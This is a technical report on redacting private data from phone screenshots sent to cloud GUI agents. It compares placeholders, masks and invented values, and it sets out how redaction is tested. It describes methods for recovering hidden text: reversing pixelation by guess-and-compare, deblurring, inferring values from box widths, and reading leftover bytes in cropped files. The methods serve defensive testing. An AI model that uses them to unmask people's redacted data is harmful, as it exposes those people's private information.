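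Some tasks need a calculation on the real values, such as finding the larger of two payments. AbI passes these calculations to a local component that returns only the result. Each result still reveals something about the values, so a model that could request enough comparisons might work out the amount of a payment.

AbI matches whole values, but screens often split them up. In Yuan and Li's example, the user's instruction contains "350 5th Avenue, Apt. 24B, New York, NY". A later screen shows "5th Ave." in one OCR box and "Apt. 24B" in another. A form then asks for the city. AbI can't link either fragment to the address because neither matches the full text, and it has no placeholder for the city alone.

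PrivacyGuard, published in October 2026, first joins text that OCR has split into separate boxes. It reads the boxes from left to right, line by line, and records which pixels each character came from, so it can recognise an address that spans several boxes and erase all of it. On PrivScreen, a public collection of phone screenshots, joining fragments raised the share of private items that PrivacyGuard found in full from 72.2% to 86.0%.

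Redacting all of a private value matters because the part left visible can identify someone. In English test prompts, AbI covered at least 80% of a private value in 82% of cases, but the entire value in only 55%. An address with the flat number still showing would count toward the first figure but not the second.

PrivacyGuard then links the fragments to one stored address, such as ADDR#2. When a form has a city field, the agent can type ADDR#2.CITY, and the client replaces it with "New York". If the stored address has no city, the client leaves the placeholder unchanged instead of filling in the full address.

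When text such as "5th Ave." fits two addresses from the same session, PrivacyGuard links it to the most recent match, which can be wrong. It chose the wrong address in 714 of 6,000 generated cases designed to be ambiguous, but made no such errors in the ordinary test sessions. An agent could still send an order to the user's old flat, so a confirmation prompt should show the restored address instead of the placeholder.

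### Leakage and task success with placeholders

Yuan and Li compared the two systems on five-turn sessions in which each turn had an instruction and a screenshot. They used two models, Qwen3.7-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash, to try to recover the private values from single turns and from all five together. In the table, a value counts as leaked if a model recovered all or part of it.

| Language and reader | AbI | PrivacyGuard | Relative reduction |
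|---|---|---|---|
| English, Gemini | 32.7% | 21.7% | 34% |
| English, Qwen | 34.9% | 20.8% | 40% |
| Chinese, Gemini | 71.6% | 14.3% | 80% |
| Chinese, Qwen | 70.2% | 12.2% | 83% |

The largest reductions come from AbI's poor results in Chinese. In English, PrivacyGuard still leaked about one value in five. Yuan and Li built this test set themselves, but PrivacyGuard also leaked less than AbI on PrivScreen, which they did not build. Readers recovered about 8% of PrivScreen's private fields after redaction by PrivacyGuard and 21–22% after redaction by AbI.

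Placeholders still reveal a little information, such as that NAME#1 appears in three places or that a number has eight digits. The two models worked out the exact value from PrivacyGuard's placeholders in 1.3–1.6% of cases with one view and 2.7–3.0% with five turns.

To test whether agents can use the placeholders, Yuan and Li wrote ten phone tasks that required a private phone number, a full address or part of an address. They ran each task three times with each of the two models. A run counted only if the agent submitted the right placeholder and the client restored the right value. They compared PrivacyGuard not with AbI itself but with a version of PrivacyGuard that, as AbI mostly does, reuses a placeholder only for exactly the same value.

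| Remote model | Exact matching only | Full PrivacyGuard | Gain in tasks needing part of an address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 8 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 0 to 6 of 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 0 to 12 of 18 |

Most of the improvement came from requests for one part of an address, which the simpler version couldn't handle at all. On the remaining 12 runs, Qwen went from 8 successes to 11 and Gemini from 7 to 8. An agent that rarely needs part of an address would therefore gain much less. Even with the full system, between a third and almost half of the runs failed.

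Ordinary tasks suffered less. On AndroidLab, a public set of 138 phone tasks, the success rates were:

| Remote model | No redaction | AbI | PrivacyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.9% | 57.2% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 55.8% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 58.7% | 55.1% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4o | 45.7% | 38.4% | 42.0% |

Only Gemini's improvement over AbI is larger than chance could easily explain. PrivacyGuard stayed within four percentage points of the unredacted agent throughout, while *CAPED* lost about 11 points on AndroidWorld. The two results aren't directly comparable, because PrivacyGuard ran with stronger models on different tasks and hides only text. PrivacyGuard would leave Bob's profile picture and the photo of Anna's child visible to the provider. To protect both text and pictures, a developer would need something like *CAPED*'s picture checks combined with PrivacyGuard's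 placeholders, which nobody has tested together.

### Masks and invented values

A client can also replace a private value with an invented one, so that "Bob" becomes "Tim" and a phone number becomes another plausible number. The screen still looks normal, which should suit a model trained on normal screens. Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared this method with three kinds of mask. They replayed recorded tasks to seven models with and without redaction, and used a judging model to score how closely the two resulting plans agreed, from 0 (unrelated) to 4 (the same). They separately tested whether two other models could read the private items in the redacted screenshots.

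| Method | Agreement, average of seven models | Agreement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Private items still recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black boxes | 1.97 | 2.63 | 2–7% |
| Mosaic | 2.06 | 3.23 | 2–6% |
| Random blocks | 2.11 | 3.03 | 12–13% |
| Invented text | 1.79 | 2.43 | 13–19% |

Invented text did worst on both counts, but the planning test put it at a disadvantage. The replay paired every version of the screenshots with the original instruction, so a model asked to message Bob might have seen only Tim's name on the screen, the same mismatch as in the Alice example. A plan to "open Tim's chat" would also differ from the original plan even if it pointed to the right row. A system that replaced the name in both the instruction and the screenshots might do much better.

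The people who marked the regions to hide missed some private text, so readers could still recover it when black boxes covered the marked regions. Readers recovered more when invented text replaced those same regions, probably because the small language model that wrote the substitutes sometimes kept part of the original. A developer can catch this with ordinary code that compares each substitute with the value it replaces. The low figure for mosaic applies only to a model that tries to read the picture, because specialised software can sometimes reverse mosaics and blurring.

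Redaction also made clicking less accurate. On 970 Android screenshots, Qwen3.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro clicked the right target in 97–98% of cases without redaction. Accuracy fell to 71–78% with black boxes and 73–79% with invented text. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest using the remote model only for planning and a local model, which could work from the original screenshot, to find the exact point to click.

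Another of their experiments suggests that people may not be good at judging what an agent needs. They hid more and more private items from GUI-Owl, starting with high-risk items that annotators had marked as unnecessary for the task. Agreement with the original plan fell fastest while they were hiding the first 60% or so of the items, all of which had been marked unnecessary. The agent seems to navigate using surrounding content that a person wouldn't need.

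Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend masking information the task doesn't need and replacing information it does need. Their live tests only partly support the masking recommendation. Masking high-risk items moderately reduced task success, but also masking medium- and low-risk items greatly reduced it.

### Choosing a method

Yuan and Li also ran a version of PrivacyGuard that erases private text without adding placeholders. Both versions use the same detector, so this is the cleanest comparison between masking and placeholders. Without redaction, Qwen3.7-Plus completed 55.8% of the AndroidLab tasks and Gemini 3 Flash completed 60.9%.

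| | Plain masking | Placeholders | Invented values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private details still recovered | 6% on PrivScreen, 2–7% in *GUIGuard-Bench* | 8% on PrivScreen | 13–19% in *GUIGuard-Bench* |
| AndroidLab tasks completed | 50.0% and 60.1% | 56.5% and 63.0% | Not measured |
| Delay per screenshot | Mostly OCR | 1.4 seconds on a 2022 phone | OCR, plus a language model for each value |
| Hardware | A phone, for text | A phone with about 1 GB of free memory | Enough for a local language model |
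| Typical failure | The agent can't use the value | The client restores the wrong value | A false value looks real |

Placeholders exposed slightly more information than erasure in these tests. Agents also completed somewhat more tasks with placeholders, though that difference could be due to chance. The stronger argument for placeholders is that some tasks are impossible without them, since an agent can't enter a phone number that the client has erased.

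Replacing sensitive text with invented values has the least evidence in its favour and the worst consequences when it fails. If the client fails to restore the original number in place of a placeholder such as PHONE#1, most forms will reject the placeholder and the user will notice. But a form will accept an invented phone number, so the courier for a delivery order will call a stranger. The invented values also have to come from a local model, because the model that writes them receives the original text.

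Agents that read the text layer can leave out parts of the screen. *CORE* (2025) has a local model choose the relevant blocks of a phone's interface and sends only those to the cloud. This reduced exposure by up to 55.6%, but task success was slightly lower than with cloud-only agents. Zhao, Zou and colleagues point out that the blocks still contain the real values, so the client would have to replace those with placeholders.

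Most of the redaction time is spent finding the private content. On a Xiaomi 12S, OCR took 1.14 of PrivacyGuard's 1.38 seconds per screenshot, and restoring values took about 0.02 seconds. *CAPED* added 2.3 seconds to each step, for a total of 10.8 seconds per step, plus 5.7 seconds at the start of each task. For a task with 20 screenshots, that is about 28 seconds for PrivacyGuard and 52 for *CAPED*. *CAPED* was measured on a computer with a separate server for the heavier models, so it would probably be slower on a phone.

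Users will notice delays of this length, and a developer may be tempted to send the original screenshot when redaction takes too long. Crowded screens would then be the most likely to be sent unredacted because they take longest to process, and they often contain the most private information. The client should hold the screenshot until redaction finishes, and stop the task if redaction fails.

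## Checking that redacted information cannot be recovered

A redacted screenshot can look safe and still reveal the information it was meant to hide. Blurring and pixelation preserve some information about the original text, and the file may still contain the pixels underneath a box that covers them on screen. The rest of the page may reveal a hidden value, and the detector may have missed another value, leaving it visible. A person inspecting the image will usually notice only the missed value, so a tester needs a separate check for each kind of failure.

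### Blur and pixelation

Pixelation divides an area into square cells and gives every pixel in a cell the cell's average colour. The result still depends on the original text, so anyone can test guesses against it. A four-digit code has only 10,000 possible values. A program can draw each one in the app's font, pixelate it with the same grid and compare it with the redacted screenshot. The closest match is probably the code.

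Suppose a four-digit code is pixelated so that each digit fills one cell, and black ink covers 15% of the cell for a 1 and 35% for an 8. On a white background, the cells average 0.85 × 255 = 217 and 0.65 × 255 = 166, so the grey value distinguishes the two digits. If one cell covers both digits, 18 and 81 produce the same average because they contain the same amount of ink. If one cell covers the whole code, the 10,000 possible codes share at most 256 grey levels, so each level matches at least 39 codes on average. An attacker would then have a short list of possible codes instead of a single answer.

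Hill, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *On the (In)effectiveness of Mosaicing and Blurring as Tools for Document Redaction*, compared the guess-and-compare method with a hidden Markov model, which infers a sequence of characters from overlapping strips of the pixelated picture. They trained the model on 10,000 generated seven-digit account numbers, a thousandth of all possible ones. Both methods recovered new numbers over a wide range of mosaic cell sizes, and accuracy fell only as the cells approached the size of the font. JPEG compression easily caused errors in the guess-and-compare method but affected the Markov model much less.

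Sentences were easier to recover than numbers because some letter sequences are more common than others. With cells as large as the font, the Markov model scored 91–96% on a scale where 100% is a perfect match and text at 70% is still easy to understand. An outside attacker first has to work out the font, the cell size and the exact position of the grid, and an error of a few pixels ruins the result. A tester should take all three from the client's settings.

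Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Blur*, reversed ordinary blur without a list of guesses. If y is the blurred picture and G is the blurring program, they search for the picture x that

minimises ‖y − G(x)‖₂

The researchers started from random noise and adjusted the image until blurring it reproduced the redacted picture, including the program's rounding. They then tested whether software could read the restored pictures. In a separate test, they trained a classifier on redacted digits whose true values were known.

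| Method | Licence-plate characters read, before and after reversal | Handwritten digits the classifier identified |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker blur | 35% and 88% | 98% |
| Stronger blur | 26% and 60% | 96% |
| 4 × 4 cells | 25% and 25% | 84% |
| 2 × 2 cells | 23% and 23% | 51% |
| One cell | 22% and 22% | 22% |

Mahloujifar and colleagues conclude that coarse pixelation is a reasonable choice for photographs, but that advice does not carry over to screen text. They consider the classifier test unrealistic because an attacker would need many labelled examples. For screen text, an attacker can make those examples by drawing text in the right font, as Hill and colleagues did. At 84% accuracy per handwritten digit, an attacker would get a whole four-digit code right about half the time. The rate for screen text could be higher because an app draws every 7 the same way, while handwriting varies.

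Vision-language models can read some degraded text without special preparation. In *Turning Unreadable Text into Evidence*, van Ess gives a single example in which Gemini 2.5 Pro read about 170 words from a deliberately blurred screenshot. In *Hawkeye*, Tang and Shin (2026) tested more than 20 models on small, sharp text, and most read at least 90% of characters when the text was about 5 pixels high. Each model looked at the image only once, and the researchers report that slower reading in several steps does substantially better. A client therefore can't assume that text in a thumbnail is hidden just because a person can't read it.

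A model's failure to read a blurred code is weaker evidence of safety than its failure to read blurred words. *Unified Diffusion Transformer for High-fidelity Text-Aware Image Restoration* (2025) found that an older Qwen model guessed damaged words well from their context, but a specialised text reader did better on short strings such as "1912". A tester should run the guess-and-compare program on codes even if the model can't read them.

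### What a solid box can reveal

A solid box removes the pixels that these methods use, which is why *CAPED* covers private pictures with a plain overlay instead of blurring them. The box has to be completely opaque. At 98% opacity, a black box over black text on a white page leaves the letters at a brightness of 0 and the background at about 5 out of 255. In the phone study, models read faint text with the same five-level difference in at least 90% of trials. A tester can check that the box is opaque by confirming that it contains exactly one colour.

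The box's width can also identify what it covers. Hill and colleagues cite a 2004 demonstration in which researchers measured which phrase from a short list best fitted a black bar. If a user has 200 contacts whose names are spread evenly over 100 pixel widths, a box exactly as wide as the name narrows the list to about two. In *Story Beyond the Eye*, Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2022) used tiny shifts in character positions to recover names from PDFs, even where the redaction tool had deleted the text under the box. The client can avoid this leak by giving every box in a list the same width, or by drawing placeholders in boxes of a fixed size.

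A tester can check redaction without having a person or model try to recover the secret. The tester prepares two screens that differ only in the secret, such as a short name and a long one, redacts both, and compares the output files. If the files are identical, they contain nothing that distinguishes those two secrets. If they differ, the tester should find out why. A different timestamp may be harmless, but a different box width reveals something about the secret's length. The tester should repeat the check with secrets of different lengths and formats, because the client may handle them differently.

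### Data left in the file

In 2023, researchers found that cropped screenshots from Google's Pixel phones could still contain part of the original picture. Trail of Bits' *How to avoid the aCropalypse* (2023) explains that the phone's editor wrote the new picture over the start of the old file without deleting what remained. A cropped picture usually takes less space, so the end of the old file survived. In one example, the visible picture ended after 697,120 of 1,044,358 bytes, leaving a third of the file. A recovery program could use those leftover bytes to restore part of the original.

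Microsoft's screenshot tool had the same flaw, known as aCropalypse. The Bentham's Gaze article *The Acropalypse vulnerability in Windows Snip and Sketch, lessons for developer-centered security* (2023) traces both cases to file-saving functions that kept old content by default. The flaw went unnoticed for years because image viewers ignore any data after the end of the image. Both companies fixed it, but Android Central's *Pixel 'aCropalypse' exploit could pose a severe data risk* warns that PNG files people had already edited and sent could remain exposed.

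An agent's client could repeat this mistake if it saves a screenshot, redacts it and writes the result to the same file. Plain boxes compress well, so the redacted picture is often smaller than the original. If the client uploads the whole file, the provider also receives the leftover bytes from the original. It is safer to copy the redacted picture's pixels into a new image in memory and encode only that image.

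A PNG file should end with an IEND marker. Stevens (2023), in *Windows 11 Snipping Tool Privacy Bug*, shows that data after this marker, or a second IEND marker, indicates leftover content. Hidden content can also be elsewhere in the file, so checking the end is not enough. Trail of Bits uses PolyTracker to find every part of a file that has no effect on the decoded picture. JPEG files may include a separate thumbnail, which the client also has to redact or remove.

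PDF reports need a similar check. *Going Through Snowden Documents, Part 9* (2026) describes a PDF published by The Intercept in which a crop setting hid parts of some pages without deleting them. Changing the setting revealed the names of intelligence staff.

Some systems also store visual tokens, the lists of numbers that a model converts a picture into. *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (2026) tested whether these tokens could reveal access codes. The researchers recovered 42 and 46 of 48 codes exactly from two models without a separate vision encoder. They recovered none from the three models with an encoder, although the tokens still showed where the code was. A team that deletes screenshots but keeps visual tokens should therefore treat the tokens as possible copies of the screenshots. Redacting the picture before the model processes it keeps the secret out of both the screenshot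 and the tokens.

### Values that the rest of the screen gives away

Completely covering a value doesn't protect it if someone can work it out from the rest of the page. Mahloujifar and colleagues give the example of a footballer whose face is hidden but whose shirt and number still identify them. Similarly, if a client hides a payment on a bank page but shows a balance of $540 before it and $481 after it, a reader can calculate that the payment was $59. To prevent this, the client has to hide at least one of the balances as well.

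Language models can also fill in missing words. *Towards Quantifying The Privacy Of Redacted Text* (2024) used a model to generate many complete texts that fitted a redacted passage, then estimated how well the redaction worked from their number and variety. Reconstruction quality fell sharply once redaction passed a certain level. A tester can use the same idea to decide how much of a message to hide around a name or diagnosis.

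*SurrogateShield* (2026) tested whether Claude could recover private values from redacted messages. Claude recovered 1.53% of the values replaced with placeholders and none of those replaced with invented values. The trial had only 100 queries, too few to establish that invented values are safer. Even if the queries were independent, the true recovery rate per query for invented values could still be almost 3%.

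Details that seem harmless separately can identify someone when combined. *SurrogateShield* cites an earlier finding that postcode, date of birth and gender uniquely identify 87% of people in the United States. During one task, an agent might capture the postcode on a shop page, the date of birth in a calendar and the gender in a profile. The tester therefore has to check whether someone could identify the person from the whole session, as well as from each screenshot.

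When a model recovers a hidden value, the tester can ask which visible details it used, mask those details and run the test again. The second run is better evidence than the model's explanation, which may be plausible but wrong.

### Items the detector misses

Suppose a phone number stays on screen for 20 screenshots, and the detector finds it 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one miss is

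1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

If the detector misses the number in even one screenshot, the provider receives it. To keep the chance of this below 1%, the detector would have to find the number in 99.95% of screenshots.

A detector's errors on similar screens are correlated. Successive screenshots often show the same number in the same font, position and colours. If a low-contrast background causes the detector to miss the number once, the same background will probably cause it to miss the number again. Many detectors also give the same output every time they receive the same picture.

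The table shows how this changes the result for 1,000 tasks with 20 screenshots each. In the middle row, each task has four different screens, and the agent captures each one five times.

| Relation between errors | Tasks that expose the number | Average exposed copies in those tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Independent in every screenshot | 642 | 1.6 |
| The same within each group of five | 185 | 5.4 |
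| The same throughout the task | 50 | 20 |

Each row has 1,000 exposed screenshots on average. Correlation concentrates them in fewer tasks, so the 64% overstates the share of tasks with a leak. But correlation can also leave the same people exposed every time. A detector that finds 95% of names on average might miss the same 5% in every task, perhaps because they are in an unfamiliar script, and people with those names would get no protection.

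Correlation also makes a test less informative than its number of screenshots suggests. If each session has m screenshots and ρ is the correlation between errors within a session, n screenshots provide about as much evidence as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 1,000 screenshots in sessions of 20, a correlation of 0.8 reduces the effective number to about 62. Tang and Shin handle a similar problem by grouping video frames by their source video when they calculate uncertainty. A redaction test should group screenshots by session, and by app or invented user if the same errors recur across sessions.

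A second detector would reduce the miss rate from 5% to 0.25% if its errors were independent of the first detector's. But Bentham's Gaze observes that separately written programs often have the same flaw, as Google's and Microsoft's screenshot tools did. Two detectors that rely on the same OCR program will both miss text that it can't read. The client can make better use of the similarity between screens by remembering each value it has found and searching for it on every later screen, though this can't remove the value from a screenshot that has already left the device.

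*ScreenLeak* (Beaumont, 2026) tested detectors on 190 invented app screens containing private information. A small specialised model found every private item on 95.3% of the screens, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on only 2–4%. The specialised model had trained on screens from the same templates, and Beaumont expects its advantage to be smaller on real screens.

The scoring also allowed incomplete boxes. A predicted box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least 30% of their combined area. A box over five digits of a 16-digit card number could meet that standard and leave the other 11 readable. Newer versions of the general models may do better, but any test of redaction should require the box to cover the whole value.

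### Testing with planted values

A planted-value test checks the finished system for all these failures. The tester can reuse the invented user from the exposure inventory and add values chosen to reveal each kind.

| Planted value | Where to put it | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| A four-digit door code | A chat message | Recovery by guessing and comparing |
| Short and long names | A contact list and a window title | Missed names and revealing box widths |
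| A delivery address | Two lines of a checkout page | Partial redaction of a value the task needs |
| A payment | A bank page with balances | Calculation from visible figures |
| A medical letter | A photo thumbnail | Text inside pictures |

Planted values have to look real. Beaumont avoided email domains reserved for examples because a detector could learn to ignore them. Some of the domains used instead happened to belong to real organisations, which a team can prevent by using domains it owns. A test also needs to plant more than one kind of value. When Beaumont asked agents to summarise tasks containing planted information, all three models avoided repeating API keys but repeated people's names in at least half of cases, which a test that planted only keys would have missed.

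The tester first runs each task in a sandbox without redaction to confirm that the values appear and the agent can finish. The tester then runs the tasks with redaction, using the real client from start to finish and including crowded screens, errors and slow OCR. A local recording of the original screens shows which values appeared in each run. The tester can then calculate leakage as in *CAPED*'s tests, but count only values that appeared on screen and that the task doesn't need. The tester counts the values the task needs separately, because the design may allow the provider to receive some of them.

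After each run, the tester searches the client's requests, saved files, crash reports and logs for each value, both as plain text and in the encodings that web addresses and requests use. If the client uses placeholders, the tester should check the logs especially carefully, because a debugging tool may record the real name after the client restores it. The tester usually cannot search the provider's copies, and so should assume that the provider keeps any value sent for the full retention period.

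Next, a strong model tries to recover the redacted values, first from single screenshots and then from the whole session. *CAPED* gave a model every screenshot from a run, and *PrivacyGuard* compared recovery from one turn with recovery from five. For this check, the model should know how the redaction works and be able to enlarge regions and take several steps. A specialised program should try to recover blurred codes, and a person should also check the screenshots. As a control, the same model guesses the values without seeing the screenshots.

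The results should distinguish full from partial recovery. For a short code, they should also give the correct code's rank among the program's guesses. If the program ranks it seventh out of 10,000, an attacker with ten attempts would get in even though the program's first guess was wrong.

The results should report task success as well as leakage, because an agent that does nothing leaks no information. Reporting how many runs completed the task without a leak prevents a team from improving one measure at the expense of the other.

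If 60 independent sessions produce no leaks, the true rate could be as high as about 5% of sessions at 95% confidence. Counting their 1,200 screenshots as independent would give a misleadingly low limit of 0.25% of screenshots. Either limit applies only to similar apps, languages and kinds of value. A pass is weak evidence about a clinic's untested app or a new layout after an update, so the team should repeat the test when the apps, detector or client change.

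How long a passed recovery test remains valid also depends on the redaction method. Anyone who keeps a blurred screenshot can try again later to recover the text with a better model. A later model can't recover pixels that an opaque box has replaced, but it may still infer the hidden value from the rest of the session.
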